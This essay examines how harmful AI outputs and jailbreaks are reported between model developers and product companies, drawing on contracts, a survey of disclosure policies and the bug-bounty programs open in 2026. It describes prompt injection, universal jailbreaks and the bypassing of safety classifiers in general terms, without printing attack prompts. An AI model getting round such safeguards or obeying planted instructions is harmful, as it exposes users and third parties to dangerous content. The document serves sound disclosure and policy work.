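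Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, which means dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity lets large projects move quickly, but it also encourages engineers to treat anything outside their part as somebody else's concern. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack modularity. If they are right, engineers are dividing responsibility by part even though a single fault can involve several parts. For example, a sexualized picture of a car accident may result from the training data, the rewritten request and a weak filter together.

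The interviews are fairly weak evidence about referrals. They were about ethics guidelines, not reports from outsiders, the researchers found some participants through existing contacts, and the work predates ChatGPT. We can't learn from them how often a company turns a report away. But they describe an attitude that would make "please contact the developer" seem like a complete answer to the person writing it.

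The same study also found pressure on companies to accept responsibility. One participant's company had canceled a contract after a customer used his team's software in a way that the press widely reported as unethical. He thought company owners acted because their public image affected their profits. Similarly, Microsoft changed Copilot Designer within days of the news coverage of Jones's letters. Publicity can make a company accept responsibility for something it had treated as another company's problem, but someone reporting a harmful output shouldn't need press coverage to get that result.

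Cobbe and colleagues add that companies often can't see enough of the system to take responsibility for all of it. They call the limit of a company's view its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with in turn, but may know nothing about anyone further away. The developer doesn't know every setting in which people use its model, and the product company doesn't know how the developer trained and tested it. When one company refers a reporter to the other, the reporter has to connect the two, despite usually knowing less than either.

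### What the contracts require

The contract between the two companies could fill some of these gaps, for example, by requiring the product company to pass on reports of harmful output. But Cobbe and colleagues observe that a large AI provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for an essential part of its business. Providers can therefore offer standard contracts on their own terms. They typically disclaim legal accountability for what happens through the use of their services and keep the right to change or withdraw those services.

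An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* made the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what people did through its app, and "solely responsible" for all use of the outputs. If a third party brought a claim related to the app, the customer had to cover OpenAI's resulting costs. The terms also stated that OpenAI did not promise to correct defects.

Those terms required the customer to notify OpenAI promptly of unauthorized access to its account or to OpenAI's services. They also required either company to give prompt notice of a legal claim if it wanted the other to cover the cost. An outsider's report that a harmless request had produced a harmful picture would normally have triggered neither duty. OpenAI promised not to use business customers' inputs and outputs to improve its services. It could look at them to enforce its policies, but it would not routinely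 learn from the harmful outputs in a customer's traffic, so reports from the customer mattered more.

OpenAI has since replaced this contract with its current Services Agreement, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The older text is evidence of how OpenAI has divided responsibility in the past, but it doesn't settle what each customer owes OpenAI today. An undated copy of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* requires OpenAI to tell customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. That would warn a product company about a lost feature, but not about a harmful output that another company's users had found.

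OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which apply alongside the main agreement, cover GPTs, the customized versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. Between the builder and OpenAI, the builder is "solely responsible" for the instructions and settings and for any output based on them. Users can use a feature in ChatGPT to report a GPT that breaks OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI can remove the GPT at any time. These terms don't require OpenAI or the builder to forward complaints to the other.

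With GPTs, the report goes first to the model developer, the reverse of what happened to Jones. This helps because OpenAI runs the system and can act immediately. But removing one GPT would only hide a problem in the underlying model, and if the fault was in the builder's instructions, the builder might never find out what went wrong.

Anthropic's *K12 terms*, which cover schools, require customers to follow the company's Usage Policy and cooperate with reasonable requests for information to support compliance with it. Anthropic uses the same clause in its terms for customers who buy through a reseller. If someone reported a harmful output in a customer's app, Anthropic could use this clause to ask how the customer was using the model. But the clause applies when Anthropic asks, so it doesn't by itself require the customer to volunteer a report. It may also fit poorly in a case like "car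 accident", where the model produced something it shouldn't have but nobody broke the Usage Policy.

Contracts can also discourage product companies from forwarding reports to the model developer. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in Anthropic's general Commercial Terms that makes the customer cover third-party claims arising from use that violates the Usage Policy. According to the site's summary, Anthropic can also suspend a customer's access over a security or compliance issue, without liability. A product company that forwards a report may therefore be giving its supplier evidence that could be used against it, though it is hard to know how many companies hold back for this reason.

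A similar problem could affect testing. An undated OpenAI agreement, published by the reseller Carahsoft, prohibits customers from bypassing the service's safety mitigations. Taken literally, this could make a product company hesitate to check a reported jailbreak itself, although OpenAI might have little reason to object to a test that helped it fix the flaw.

When a product company gets the model through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, a third company is involved. Referring the reporter to the developer is then even less useful, because the developer usually has no record of the exchange. The cloud host can more easily reach the product company, which is its direct customer. In its advice to Azure customers about blocking harmful responses, Microsoft also assumes that the product company is responsible for some of the fixes.

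All these contracts mainly settle who pays if something goes wrong, which is separate from who can fix it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. By that standard, both companies had a responsibility to act on the car-accident pictures, because OpenAI had built the model, while Microsoft controlled the product's safeguards and had Jones's examples.

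### A better filter or a better model

A second invented example makes it possible to compare their contributions. Suppose a product receives 10,000 harmless requests a day. The model produces a harmful output for 1% of them, or 100 requests, and the product company's filter stops 90% of those. The remaining 10 reach users:

10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.90) = 10

For this product, halving the model's error rate has the same effect as halving the share of harmful outputs that the filter misses. Five harmful outputs a day would reach users if the model erred in only 0.5% of requests, or if the filter stopped 95% of the harmful outputs. The two changes have different effects when a second company uses the same model. Suppose Company B has as many requests as Company A, but its filter stops only half of the harmful outputs.

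| Change | Reach A's users per day | Reach B's users per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| A's filter stops 95% | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Model errs in 0.5% of requests | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Both | 2.5 | 25 | 27.5 |

The better model prevents 30 harmful outputs a day and the better filter prevents five, which is a strong reason to make sure the developer hears about the flaw. But if the better model takes 60 days to arrive and Company A can improve its filter today, A's users will see 600 harmful outputs in that time if A waits, and 300 if it doesn't. Company A should therefore improve its filter immediately, even though the developer's fix will eventually prevent more harmful outputs.

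A stricter filter can also block more acceptable outputs. Of the 10,000 requests, 9,900 produce acceptable outputs. If the new filter wrongly blocks an extra 1% of those, it blocks 99 acceptable outputs to stop five harmful ones. Company A might accept this for two months but not forever. Blocking only the reported request could affect far fewer acceptable outputs, though Microsoft's experience with "automobile accident" shows how easily a narrow block can miss a different wording.

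The example also treats the filter as equally good at catching every kind of harmful output, which is unlikely. The 10 outputs that get through might all be of one kind that the filter never catches, and then making it better at catching other kinds would not fix the reported flaw. This is a real risk because users and outside red-teamers see only what the filter misses, so their reports will tend to be about the kinds it is worst at catching.

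The two companies could also honestly disagree about how serious the flaw is. Suppose a harmful output appears in 1% of attempts when testing the model directly, but in 0.1% when testing Company A's product. After 100 independent attempts, someone testing the model would have a 63% chance of having seen at least one, and someone testing the product about a 10% chance. The developer would find this flaw more easily, but the product company would have the advantage if the product's instructions caused the flaw. Both companies therefore need to test and to compare what they tested.

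### The case for referral

The best argument for referral is that only the developer can retrain its model. As in the example, a better model protects every product built on it, including those whose owners have weak filters or have never heard of the flaw. A product company that tries to handle everything itself may block the harmful output in its own app but leave users of other products exposed.

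Sending the reporter directly to the developer can also save time. If 50 product companies each investigate the same flaw and then forward it, the developer's staff have to work out that the 50 reports match before they can start on a fix. The product company might also introduce mistakes when summarizing a technical finding that its staff don't fully understand. Cobbe and colleagues note that customers of AI services may be small companies with no AI expertise and no access to the provider's systems. The red-teamer and the developer's engineers may make far more progress by talking directly.

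Some reporters will prefer a referral too. They may want to decide who learns their name, receive credit or payment from the developer, and limit how many people know the details of a dangerous jailbreak.

These are good arguments for involving the developer early, but not for closing the product company's case. The company can still add a temporary safeguard, look up the model version and check its logs. A referral alone is enough only if the product company has established that its product isn't affected, or if it has done what it can and the reporter wants to deal only with the developer.

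### What forwarding changes

To forward a report, the product company asks the reporter for permission to share it, then sends it to the model developer with the information the reporter lacks. This would include the model and version, the time of the request, the instructions the product added, and whether any filter flagged the output. The product company can block the reported request in the meantime.

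The main advantage is that the product company's case stays open, so somebody notices when a handoff fails. Return to the three handoffs that each succeed 70% of the time. If the product company checks on each one and tries again once when it fails, and the second attempt also has a 70% chance, then each handoff succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.3², or 91%. The share of reports that get all the way through rises from 34% to about 75%:

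0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.754

That is probably optimistic, because a developer that ignored the first message may well ignore the second for the same reason. Still, it illustrates that following up can help a great deal even if nobody gets better at handling reports.

A product company may also get more attention from the developer than a stranger would, because it is a paying customer and may have a contact there. This advantage depends on the company's size. Microsoft could expect a reply from OpenAI, but a small app maker has little leverage over its developer and may wait as long as any outsider.

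A product company that receives many complaints can't sensibly forward them all, so its staff must first spend time removing duplicates and checking which complaints describe a real flaw. The company also has to protect users' private information, and it may not want to reveal the instructions it gives the model to a supplier that sells a competing product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves. A developer could make forwarding easier by promising to keep these details confidential and not to punish a product company for reporting a flaw in good faith.

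The reporter also needs to know that the report was forwarded. Microsoft later said it had passed Jones's feedback to OpenAI, but Jones reported hearing nothing back, so he could not tell whether the referral had failed. If he had received a short message saying when the feedback was forwarded, which team received it and when to expect an update, he would have known whether he needed to do anything more.

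The developer does not have to accept a forwarded report. If its rules exclude harmful outputs, it can close even a complete, well-documented report from a customer.

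## What AI companies' disclosure policies accepted, 2018 to 2025

Piao and colleagues read the disclosure policies of companies that build AI products to find out how common such exclusions are. They chose 264 from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes in nine AI categories, including coding assistants, chatbot platforms and data science tools. They counted a company with several products once, under its most important product. They left out companies that only add a chatbot to their website or sell AI consulting.

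To find each company's disclosure policy, the researchers checked bug bounty platforms, search engines, the company's website and its security.txt file, which lists security contacts in a standard format. They found 168 policies, some little more than an email address. They split each policy into standard parts, such as which products outsiders may test, which flaws qualify and whether there is a safe harbor.

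Forty-eight companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and the researchers sorted 422 passages from those policies by topic. Two of the researchers first sorted the same 100 passages independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The team also compared archived versions of these companies' policies and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025.

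### Who had a channel, and who mentioned AI

Ninety-six of the 264 companies, or 36%, had no channel for reporting flaws. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure program, and the remaining 21 gave only a contact address. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but they note that an outsider would probably have missed them too.

Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI in their disclosure policies. The share was 48% among model developers and 17% among the others. Only 8% of model developers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies whose main product was a data science or machine learning platform. An outsider is therefore more likely to find a reporting channel at the company that trained a model than at most other AI companies.

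Policies that mentioned AI also tended to have better terms for reporters. 67% offered a safe harbor, compared with 18% of other policies, and 65% gave a timeline for responding, compared with 31%. This is probably because companies with well-developed programs write more complete policies in general, not because mentioning AI leads to better terms.

The first AI-related change came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Asana, which makes project management software, made the next one when it agreed to consider reports of prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone plants text that makes an AI system do something its user didn't ask for. The study dates Asana's change to March 2020 in one passage and June 2020 in another. Both dates look suspiciously early because, according to the same study, prompt injection became widely discussed only after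 ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Three companies made AI-related changes in 2021 and 2022, seven in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in 2025, up to August. Written rules about AI flaws were thus still rare when Jones contacted OpenAI in December 2023, though OpenAI had started a bug bounty program that April. Hackers found 14 flaws within a day of its start, as Pringle reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (2023).

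### Three profiles

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three profiles: 46 were proactive, 115 silent and 103 restrictive. Each profile includes companies that would give a reporter quite different experiences.

| Profile | Companies | What a reporter finds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 9 | An invitation to report AI flaws, with explanations of what qualifies | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic |
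| Proactive | 29 | AI products or flaws on the ordinary list, with little explanation | Amazon, Apple, Nvidia |
| Proactive | 8 | No reward for AI issues, but another place to send them | OpenAI, Cohere, GitHub |
| Silent | 66 | A policy that doesn't mention AI | Cursor |
| Silent | 49 | A policy that doesn't mention AI, on a bounty platform whose form has a category for it | |
| Restrictive | 96 | No channel | |
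| Restrictive | 7 | An explicit refusal of AI reports | Tripadvisor, Skroutz |

"Restrictive" is a slightly misleading name, because nearly all of these companies have no channel for reports of any kind. Only seven considered AI reports and refused them, and one of those, the bank Nubank, described its refusal as temporary. The study counts 48 companies that address AI, although the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53.

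A "proactive" company has told reporters what it accepts, which at least saves them from preparing a report for the wrong channel. The label doesn't mean that the company accepts reports of harmful outputs. Google and OpenAI are both labeled proactive, and both excluded such reports from their bounties.

Companies whose policies do not mention AI are the hardest to judge, because they may still accept AI reports. Cursor is one of these companies, yet it has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through its AI agent. Ten companies in the sample also ran private bounties whose rules the researchers could not see. The study is good evidence of what companies told outsiders in writing, but not of how they handled the reports they received.

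### Which flaws qualified

The researchers counted how often policies declared each type of AI flaw eligible or ineligible, and the table gives a selection. These counts are safer to use than the paper's percentages, which vary slightly from place to place (the acceptance rate for harmful output is 45% in one place and 42% in another).

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
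| Getting around limits on what a user may do | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies almost always accepted flaws that resemble ordinary hacking but disagreed about flaws in what the model writes or draws. The numbers are small, so one or two changed policies could noticeably alter the balance for harmful output. The row for harmful output also combines offensive content with technically insecure output, so it doesn't show how many companies would have accepted Jones's car-accident pictures. Across the whole sample, the authors estimate that only 5% of companies accepted reports about content problems such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation.

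Thirty-three bounty programs published rewards that covered AI flaws, and 20 of them offered the same amounts as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, often because the company considered its AI products core assets, and four paid less. Some companies thus valued reports of AI flaws highly, but only for the types of flaw they recognized.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that it was often unclear which reports were eligible, even after a close reading of the documentation. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, so some reports are never assessed for eligibility.

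### What goes wrong in public

The policies' priorities don't seem to match the failures recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that journalists, researchers and users contribute to. Of 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, Piao and colleagues linked 320 to companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of these, and misinformation for 15%. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention in their policies to model theft and to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, but these made up less than 10% of the incidents.

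The database probably overstates the share of content problems, because a journalist can see an offensive picture and write about it but usually never hears about a security hole that a company quietly fixes. The researchers acknowledge this bias, and add that misinformation is likely to attract coverage because it is politically sensitive. Still, about 41% of the recorded incidents were content problems, and the bias is no reason to think they are rare. The figures support having some way to report content problems, though not necessarily a bug bounty.

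Companies were also slow to list some purely technical flaws. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but the first companies in the sample to explicitly accept reports of such attacks, Google and Microsoft, did so in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks. These dates mark when companies gave outsiders clear notice. Companies may have accepted and acted on reports of either type earlier, under their general rules.

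### Whether a harmful output is a vulnerability

Part of this dispute is about the word, since security teams look for something an attacker could exploit, as Microsoft's did when it closed Jones's case. Companies have also given practical reasons for excluding harmful outputs. When Piao and colleagues counted reasons for excluding AI flaws, eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five mentioned problems reproducing the flaw, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch it.

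When Google (2023) first set out its rules for AI flaws, it excluded offensive or false content generated "in your own session". This is fair for some deliberate misuse, since someone who tricks a chatbot into being rude has harmed nobody else. It is not a good reason to exclude output that affects people outside the session, as a fake explicit picture of a real person does, or output from harmless requests. A user who types "car accident" and gets a sexualized picture is affected by a problem they did nothing to cause.

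In a late 2024 post, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google made the argument more cautiously. It said the impact of a jailbreak is hard to assess, partly because the jailbreak takes place in the user's own session, but conceded that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects".

Google also argued that the risk of abuse is often inherent to a product's features, and Piao and colleagues took their paper's title from this argument. For example, an image generator that can draw a battle for a history teacher can also draw one for somebody who enjoys gore. Piao and colleagues compare this to spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop correcting the grammar of abusive messages. Google's 2023 rules also excluded harmful answers that people could already find online. These are serious arguments about deliberate misuse, where the user wants the harmful result. They do not apply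 to the car-accident pictures, because no useful feature of Copilot Designer depended on adding women in underwear to a crash.

The argument that companies can't fix harmful outputs is harder to dismiss. OpenAI says on its bounty page that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Google wrote in a 2024 post that a model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be infeasible.

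Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know about, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. The two sides can both be right, since the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that safeguards had improved but that it could still bypass them in every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). Software also keeps having security holes, and companies still fix the ones that people report.

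The infinite number of jailbreaks matters mostly for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who finds one wording blocked will try another. An ordinary user who wants a picture of a car accident isn't trying to get around the block, so blocking the most common wordings can prevent much of the harm, even though some, like "automobile accident", will still work. OpenAI's remaining argument is that a model's tendency to sexualize women may need retraining and may never disappear completely. That affects how the company measures success, but it doesn't justify rejecting the report.

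Rare flaws are hard to reproduce in both cases. Google's staff said they could not tell whether they were testing incorrectly, the report was wrong, or the problem just occurred "about once every hundred times". A clear video of the bad output was sometimes not enough. But difficulty reproducing rare flaws is a bad reason to exclude them all, because a harmful picture that appears in 1% of attempts will still reach many people if the product has millions of users.

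### A bounty, a feedback button or neither

Google has also argued that a reward program is not "the right format" for content problems, in a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It prefers the feedback buttons in its products because they record the context and the model version, which its safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training" (Kotsovinos and Flynn, *How we're securing the AI frontier*, 2025). OpenAI likewise directs people to a separate form for model behavior, and its bounty page extends safe harbor to research on model behavior.

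A feedback button suits an ordinary user who got one bad picture from a harmless request, because it takes a few seconds and collects details the user probably doesn't know. It suits a red-teamer much less well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's buttons and got no acknowledgment and no way to track their reports. They also found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single response. Someone who has found the same problem with 20 harmless requests would have a similar difficulty, because they need to report the pattern across all 20.

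Other channels can be just as unresponsive. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, but it shows how a company can publish an address for reports and still leave the reporter not knowing whether anyone has read the message.

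Critics say that excluding jailbreaks from disclosure programs leaves researchers with no safe place to report them. This argument is most convincing for jailbreaks too dangerous to publish. Someone in Jones's position can go public instead, but that is risky for an employee, and most people who find a harmful image won't get a journalist interested in it.

Several of the companies' arguments work better against paying for reports than against accepting them. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it explained in a 2024 post that it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. That difficulty largely disappears if nobody is competing for money. Duplicates may even be useful, since 50 independent reports of the same harmless request suggest that the problem affects many users.

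Accepting more reports would still cost money. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have welcomed bounties for finding ways around AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But they warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, and that a company should have good basic security first. They also left open how to judge how severe a weakness is when nobody knows where a model will be used. A model developer faces that question whenever a report lacks information about the product.

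Piao and colleagues recommend dedicated safety reporting channels, monitoring of how people use the products, and sharing data with outside researchers. They do not argue that companies should add content problems to their bounties. That seems right for harmless requests, because a company can give the reporter a case number and an answer without calling the result a vulnerability or paying for it. OpenAI (2026) has since moved a little further with a safety bounty. It excludes jailbreaks, but the company may consider other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

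### Forward the report, or name the model

The study also recommends that companies building on someone else's model either run a disclosure program and forward relevant reports to the model developer, or say clearly which AI services they use and direct researchers to the right policy at each developer. It suggests that dependence on outside models may explain why so few product companies mention AI in their policies, since the flaw may be in a model they don't control.

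Naming the model takes much less work. A small company with no security staff could do it with a few lines on its website, and a reporter would no longer have to guess which developer to contact. The company would need to include the model's version and keep the page up to date, because a developer can't do much with a report about a model that the product stopped using last month.

But a product company that names the model is still referring people to the developer. Jones already knew which model Copilot Designer used, and he still reported hearing nothing from OpenAI. Naming the model helps even less if the developer's policy excludes harmful outputs, because the developer will then reject the reports.

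Forwarding deals with more of these problems if the product company keeps its own case open. The study doesn't test this, because it reviewed policies and did not track reports from one company to another. It doesn't report how many of the 264 companies forward anything, or show whether developers respond faster to a customer than to a stranger. Its recommendation is a sensible inference from how companies build AI products, but it isn't yet backed by evidence that either option gets more flaws fixed.

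The sample also underrepresents smaller companies, where the recommendation matters most, because Gartner's lists favor established products. Piao and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to smaller companies that assemble products from off-the-shelf AI components. Their preliminary look at such companies suggested that few if any had begun to address AI flaws in their policies. They first released the study in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026, and some of the larger companies' rules have changed since they collected them. A small company with no policy could reasonably start by publishing a contact address and the name and version of its model, provided that someone reads the messages and checks whether the company's own product needs a temporary block.

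## The reporting channels open in 2026 and their terms

OpenAI and Anthropic both opened new channels in 2026, but each company handles security holes, jailbreaks, harmful actions by AI agents and bad answers separately, so someone who finds a problem first has to work out which kind it is. Both companies also pay for universal jailbreaks that extract information about biological threats, but participants have to sign confidentiality agreements.

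### OpenAI's safety bounty and biology program

OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, for problems that could cause harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. Much of the program concerns agents, AI systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing the web. A report can qualify if text planted by an attacker makes someone else's agent do something harmful or leak private information. The attack has to work at least half the time. OpenAI will also consider other harmful actions by its agents, outputs that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning, and ways to get around account bans.

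OpenAI's staff may move a report between the safety bounty and the older security bounty, depending on which team is responsible. By contrast, Microsoft's security team closed Jones's case in December 2023 instead of sending it to the people who ran Copilot Designer. But moving a report between two teams at OpenAI doesn't help a product company whose app has the same problem.

The car-accident pictures wouldn't fit this bounty well. They didn't come from a jailbreak, which OpenAI excludes, but it also excludes general ways around its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. The reporter would have to rely on the case-by-case exception for directly harmful flaws with a discrete fix. Blocking one request might count as such a fix, but retraining the model probably wouldn't. OpenAI's separate form for model behavior looks like a better choice, even though it isn't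 part of the bounty.

Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI runs its safety and security bounties on Bugcrowd, and that the security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top safety reward as $7,500, for serious flaws that the reporter can reproduce consistently. Briefly reposts other outlets' news, so this figure is less certain than those OpenAI publishes.

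OpenAI pays much more for jailbreaks in biology. In April, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of the company's test questions. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the April terms, someone who found a second universal jailbreak was promised no reward but was still bound by the agreement.

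### Anthropic's programs and mailboxes

Anthropic also runs a private program for biology. The company's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that check for dangerous content. Accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions to test with and free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current filters. Using this copy should make their results easier for the company to reproduce.

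One stated aim of this program is to give people a central, legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public, but only accepted participants can submit reports. Someone who sees a jailbreak on social media and wants to warn Anthropic quickly is unlikely to apply, wait for an invitation and sign a contract first.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of models and problems with the content of their answers, but invites people to email reports of jailbreaks and other safety issues to a user-safety address. The May 2026 rules for its public security bounty exclude the same problems and give a different address. Anthropic doesn't explain how the two mailboxes differ, so a reporter could reasonably choose either.

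Anthropic promises in both documents to acknowledge a submission within three business days. But the promise appears among terms for security vulnerabilities, and it isn't clear whether it covers jailbreaks sent to the mailboxes. A reporter who sends in 20 examples of harmful text therefore can't count on a reply by a definite date.

Anthropic's most open program covers cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with hacking. The company announced it on June 30, 2026, and limited it to Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the program pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

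Anthropic has also published a list of what Fable 5's cyber filters should block and allow. For example, they should block requests for ransomware or help developing exploits, but allow debugging and fixing known flaws. The filters also block many low-risk requests as a precaution. A reporter can use the list to judge whether a result is a real failure before submitting it.

It is harder to find a channel for reports about products that other companies run. Anthropic's disclosure policy does not cover systems that a third party owns or operates, and Anthropic tells researchers to follow that party's rules. If a vulnerability affects several AI services, Anthropic asks the researcher to report it separately to each company, so whether the other companies hear about it depends on the researcher.

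Anthropic has a better arrangement for ordinary security flaws. A researcher who submits a report to its public bounty gives Anthropic the right to share the details with third parties that need them for a fix. Anthropic may also pay the researcher $100 if it coordinates a repair that another company carries out. Anthropic therefore already has terms for forwarding reports, but the program they belong to excludes harmful outputs.

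### Google, xAI and the product companies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. They say Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and content problems from any disclosure programs they have. Google's AI reward program, which offered up to $20,000 when it opened in 2025, directs reports of content problems to the feedback buttons in its products.

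When they tried those buttons, the choices included "Offensive/Unsafe" and "Took a harmful action". Google also has a form for content that breaks the law in the user's country, but Google warns that submitting it does not guarantee action.

Under SpaceXAI's bounty terms, people should send model issues to a safety mailbox. Barton-Cooper therefore used the correct channel for his October 2025 report, which received only an automated reply.

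Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may make companies reluctant to answer. They cite legal scholars who warned that a record of known risks could later help prove a developer negligent. That fear may influence some companies, but the essay offers no direct evidence that it caused the silence at SpaceXAI. Ignoring a report also wouldn't remove the record, since the sender would still have the email.

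Both men have a stake in this dispute. Barton-Cooper sent the unanswered report, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI. FAR.AI could benefit from more demand for outside testing. Gleave also knows from this work how developers respond to reports. He says that even with his contacts, developers dispute how severe a finding is and set their own dates for fixing it.

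At least one of their claims is too strong. They write that someone outside the bounty programs has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak about chemical or biological weapons directly to a developer, but Anthropic invites emailed reports of jailbreaks and doesn't exclude that subject. Their complaint that reports often fail to reach the right team is easier to accept, given the two addresses and the unclear promise of a reply. Google says it doesn't run a disclosure program for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. That may explain why it doesn't pay for each report, but not why it doesn't acknowledge the reports.

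Piao and colleagues surveyed policies in 2025. Among companies that build products on other companies' models, Microsoft explained which AI flaws qualified, while Cursor's policy didn't mention AI. Someone who gets a harmful answer from Claude inside Cursor would do better to send the same report to both Cursor and Anthropic than to guess which company caused it.

| Channel | What it accepts | Payment | Confidentiality | Promised reply | Other companies |
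|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information, account evasion; no jailbreaks | Up to $7,500, according to Briefly | None stated at launch | None stated at launch | Some agent tests must follow third parties' terms |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | None stated | OpenAI's models only |
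| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix | None stated | Sharing a jailbreak needs Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | No agreement; both sides coordinate publication | None stated at launch | Reporter may tell them |
| Anthropic public security bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Yes | No publication until Anthropic confirms in writing | Three business days | Reporter may tell them about similar flaws |
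| Anthropic mailboxes | Jailbreaks and other model safety issues | None offered | Unclear | Unclear | Separate report to each company |
| Google feedback buttons | Individual responses | None | No agreement | No acknowledgment when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them | Google's products only |
| SpaceXAI mailbox | Model issues | Outside the bounty | No agreement | Automated reply in the one known case | Not stated in the bounty's referral |

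### What a confidentiality agreement forbids

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may tell people that the program exists and that they are taking part. They may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company has fixed it. They must also keep the test questions, safeguard details and other participants' names secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a similarly broad rule from OpenAI: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

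The companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, including the danger of publishing a working jailbreak before they have fixed it. Publishing the test questions would ruin the test, because people could look for prompts that worked only on those questions. A description of the filters could also help the next attacker.

These reasons are weaker once the company has fixed the jailbreak, but they don't disappear, because a small variation might still work or the same method might succeed against another company's model. This could justify keeping the exact prompt secret for a long time, but not forbidding the researcher from ever saying that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise under which harmful outputs and full prompts stay confidential, but researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix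 or an agreed period.

The agreements cause a different problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose a researcher in Anthropic's biology bounty finds one and suspects that it also works on OpenAI's latest model. Under the program's rules, she needs Anthropic's express consent before sharing the jailbreak with OpenAI. Anthropic promises in its disclosure policy and public security bounty to "never attempt to restrict" reports about similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services, but the biology program's rules don't include that promise.

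She could run her own test on OpenAI's model and argue that the result is a separate finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether these agreements allow reports to a second company. If OpenAI accepts her into its own program, she signs another agreement, which may stop her from telling Anthropic what she found there. Both companies could then have her reports without either knowing that the other has the same problem, and a third company with the same weakness would not be told about it.

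The safest time for a researcher to ask for written permission to notify other affected developers is before signing. If the company refuses, the researcher at least knows its position. Researchers who already have a jailbreak have more room to negotiate than those who join first and find one later.

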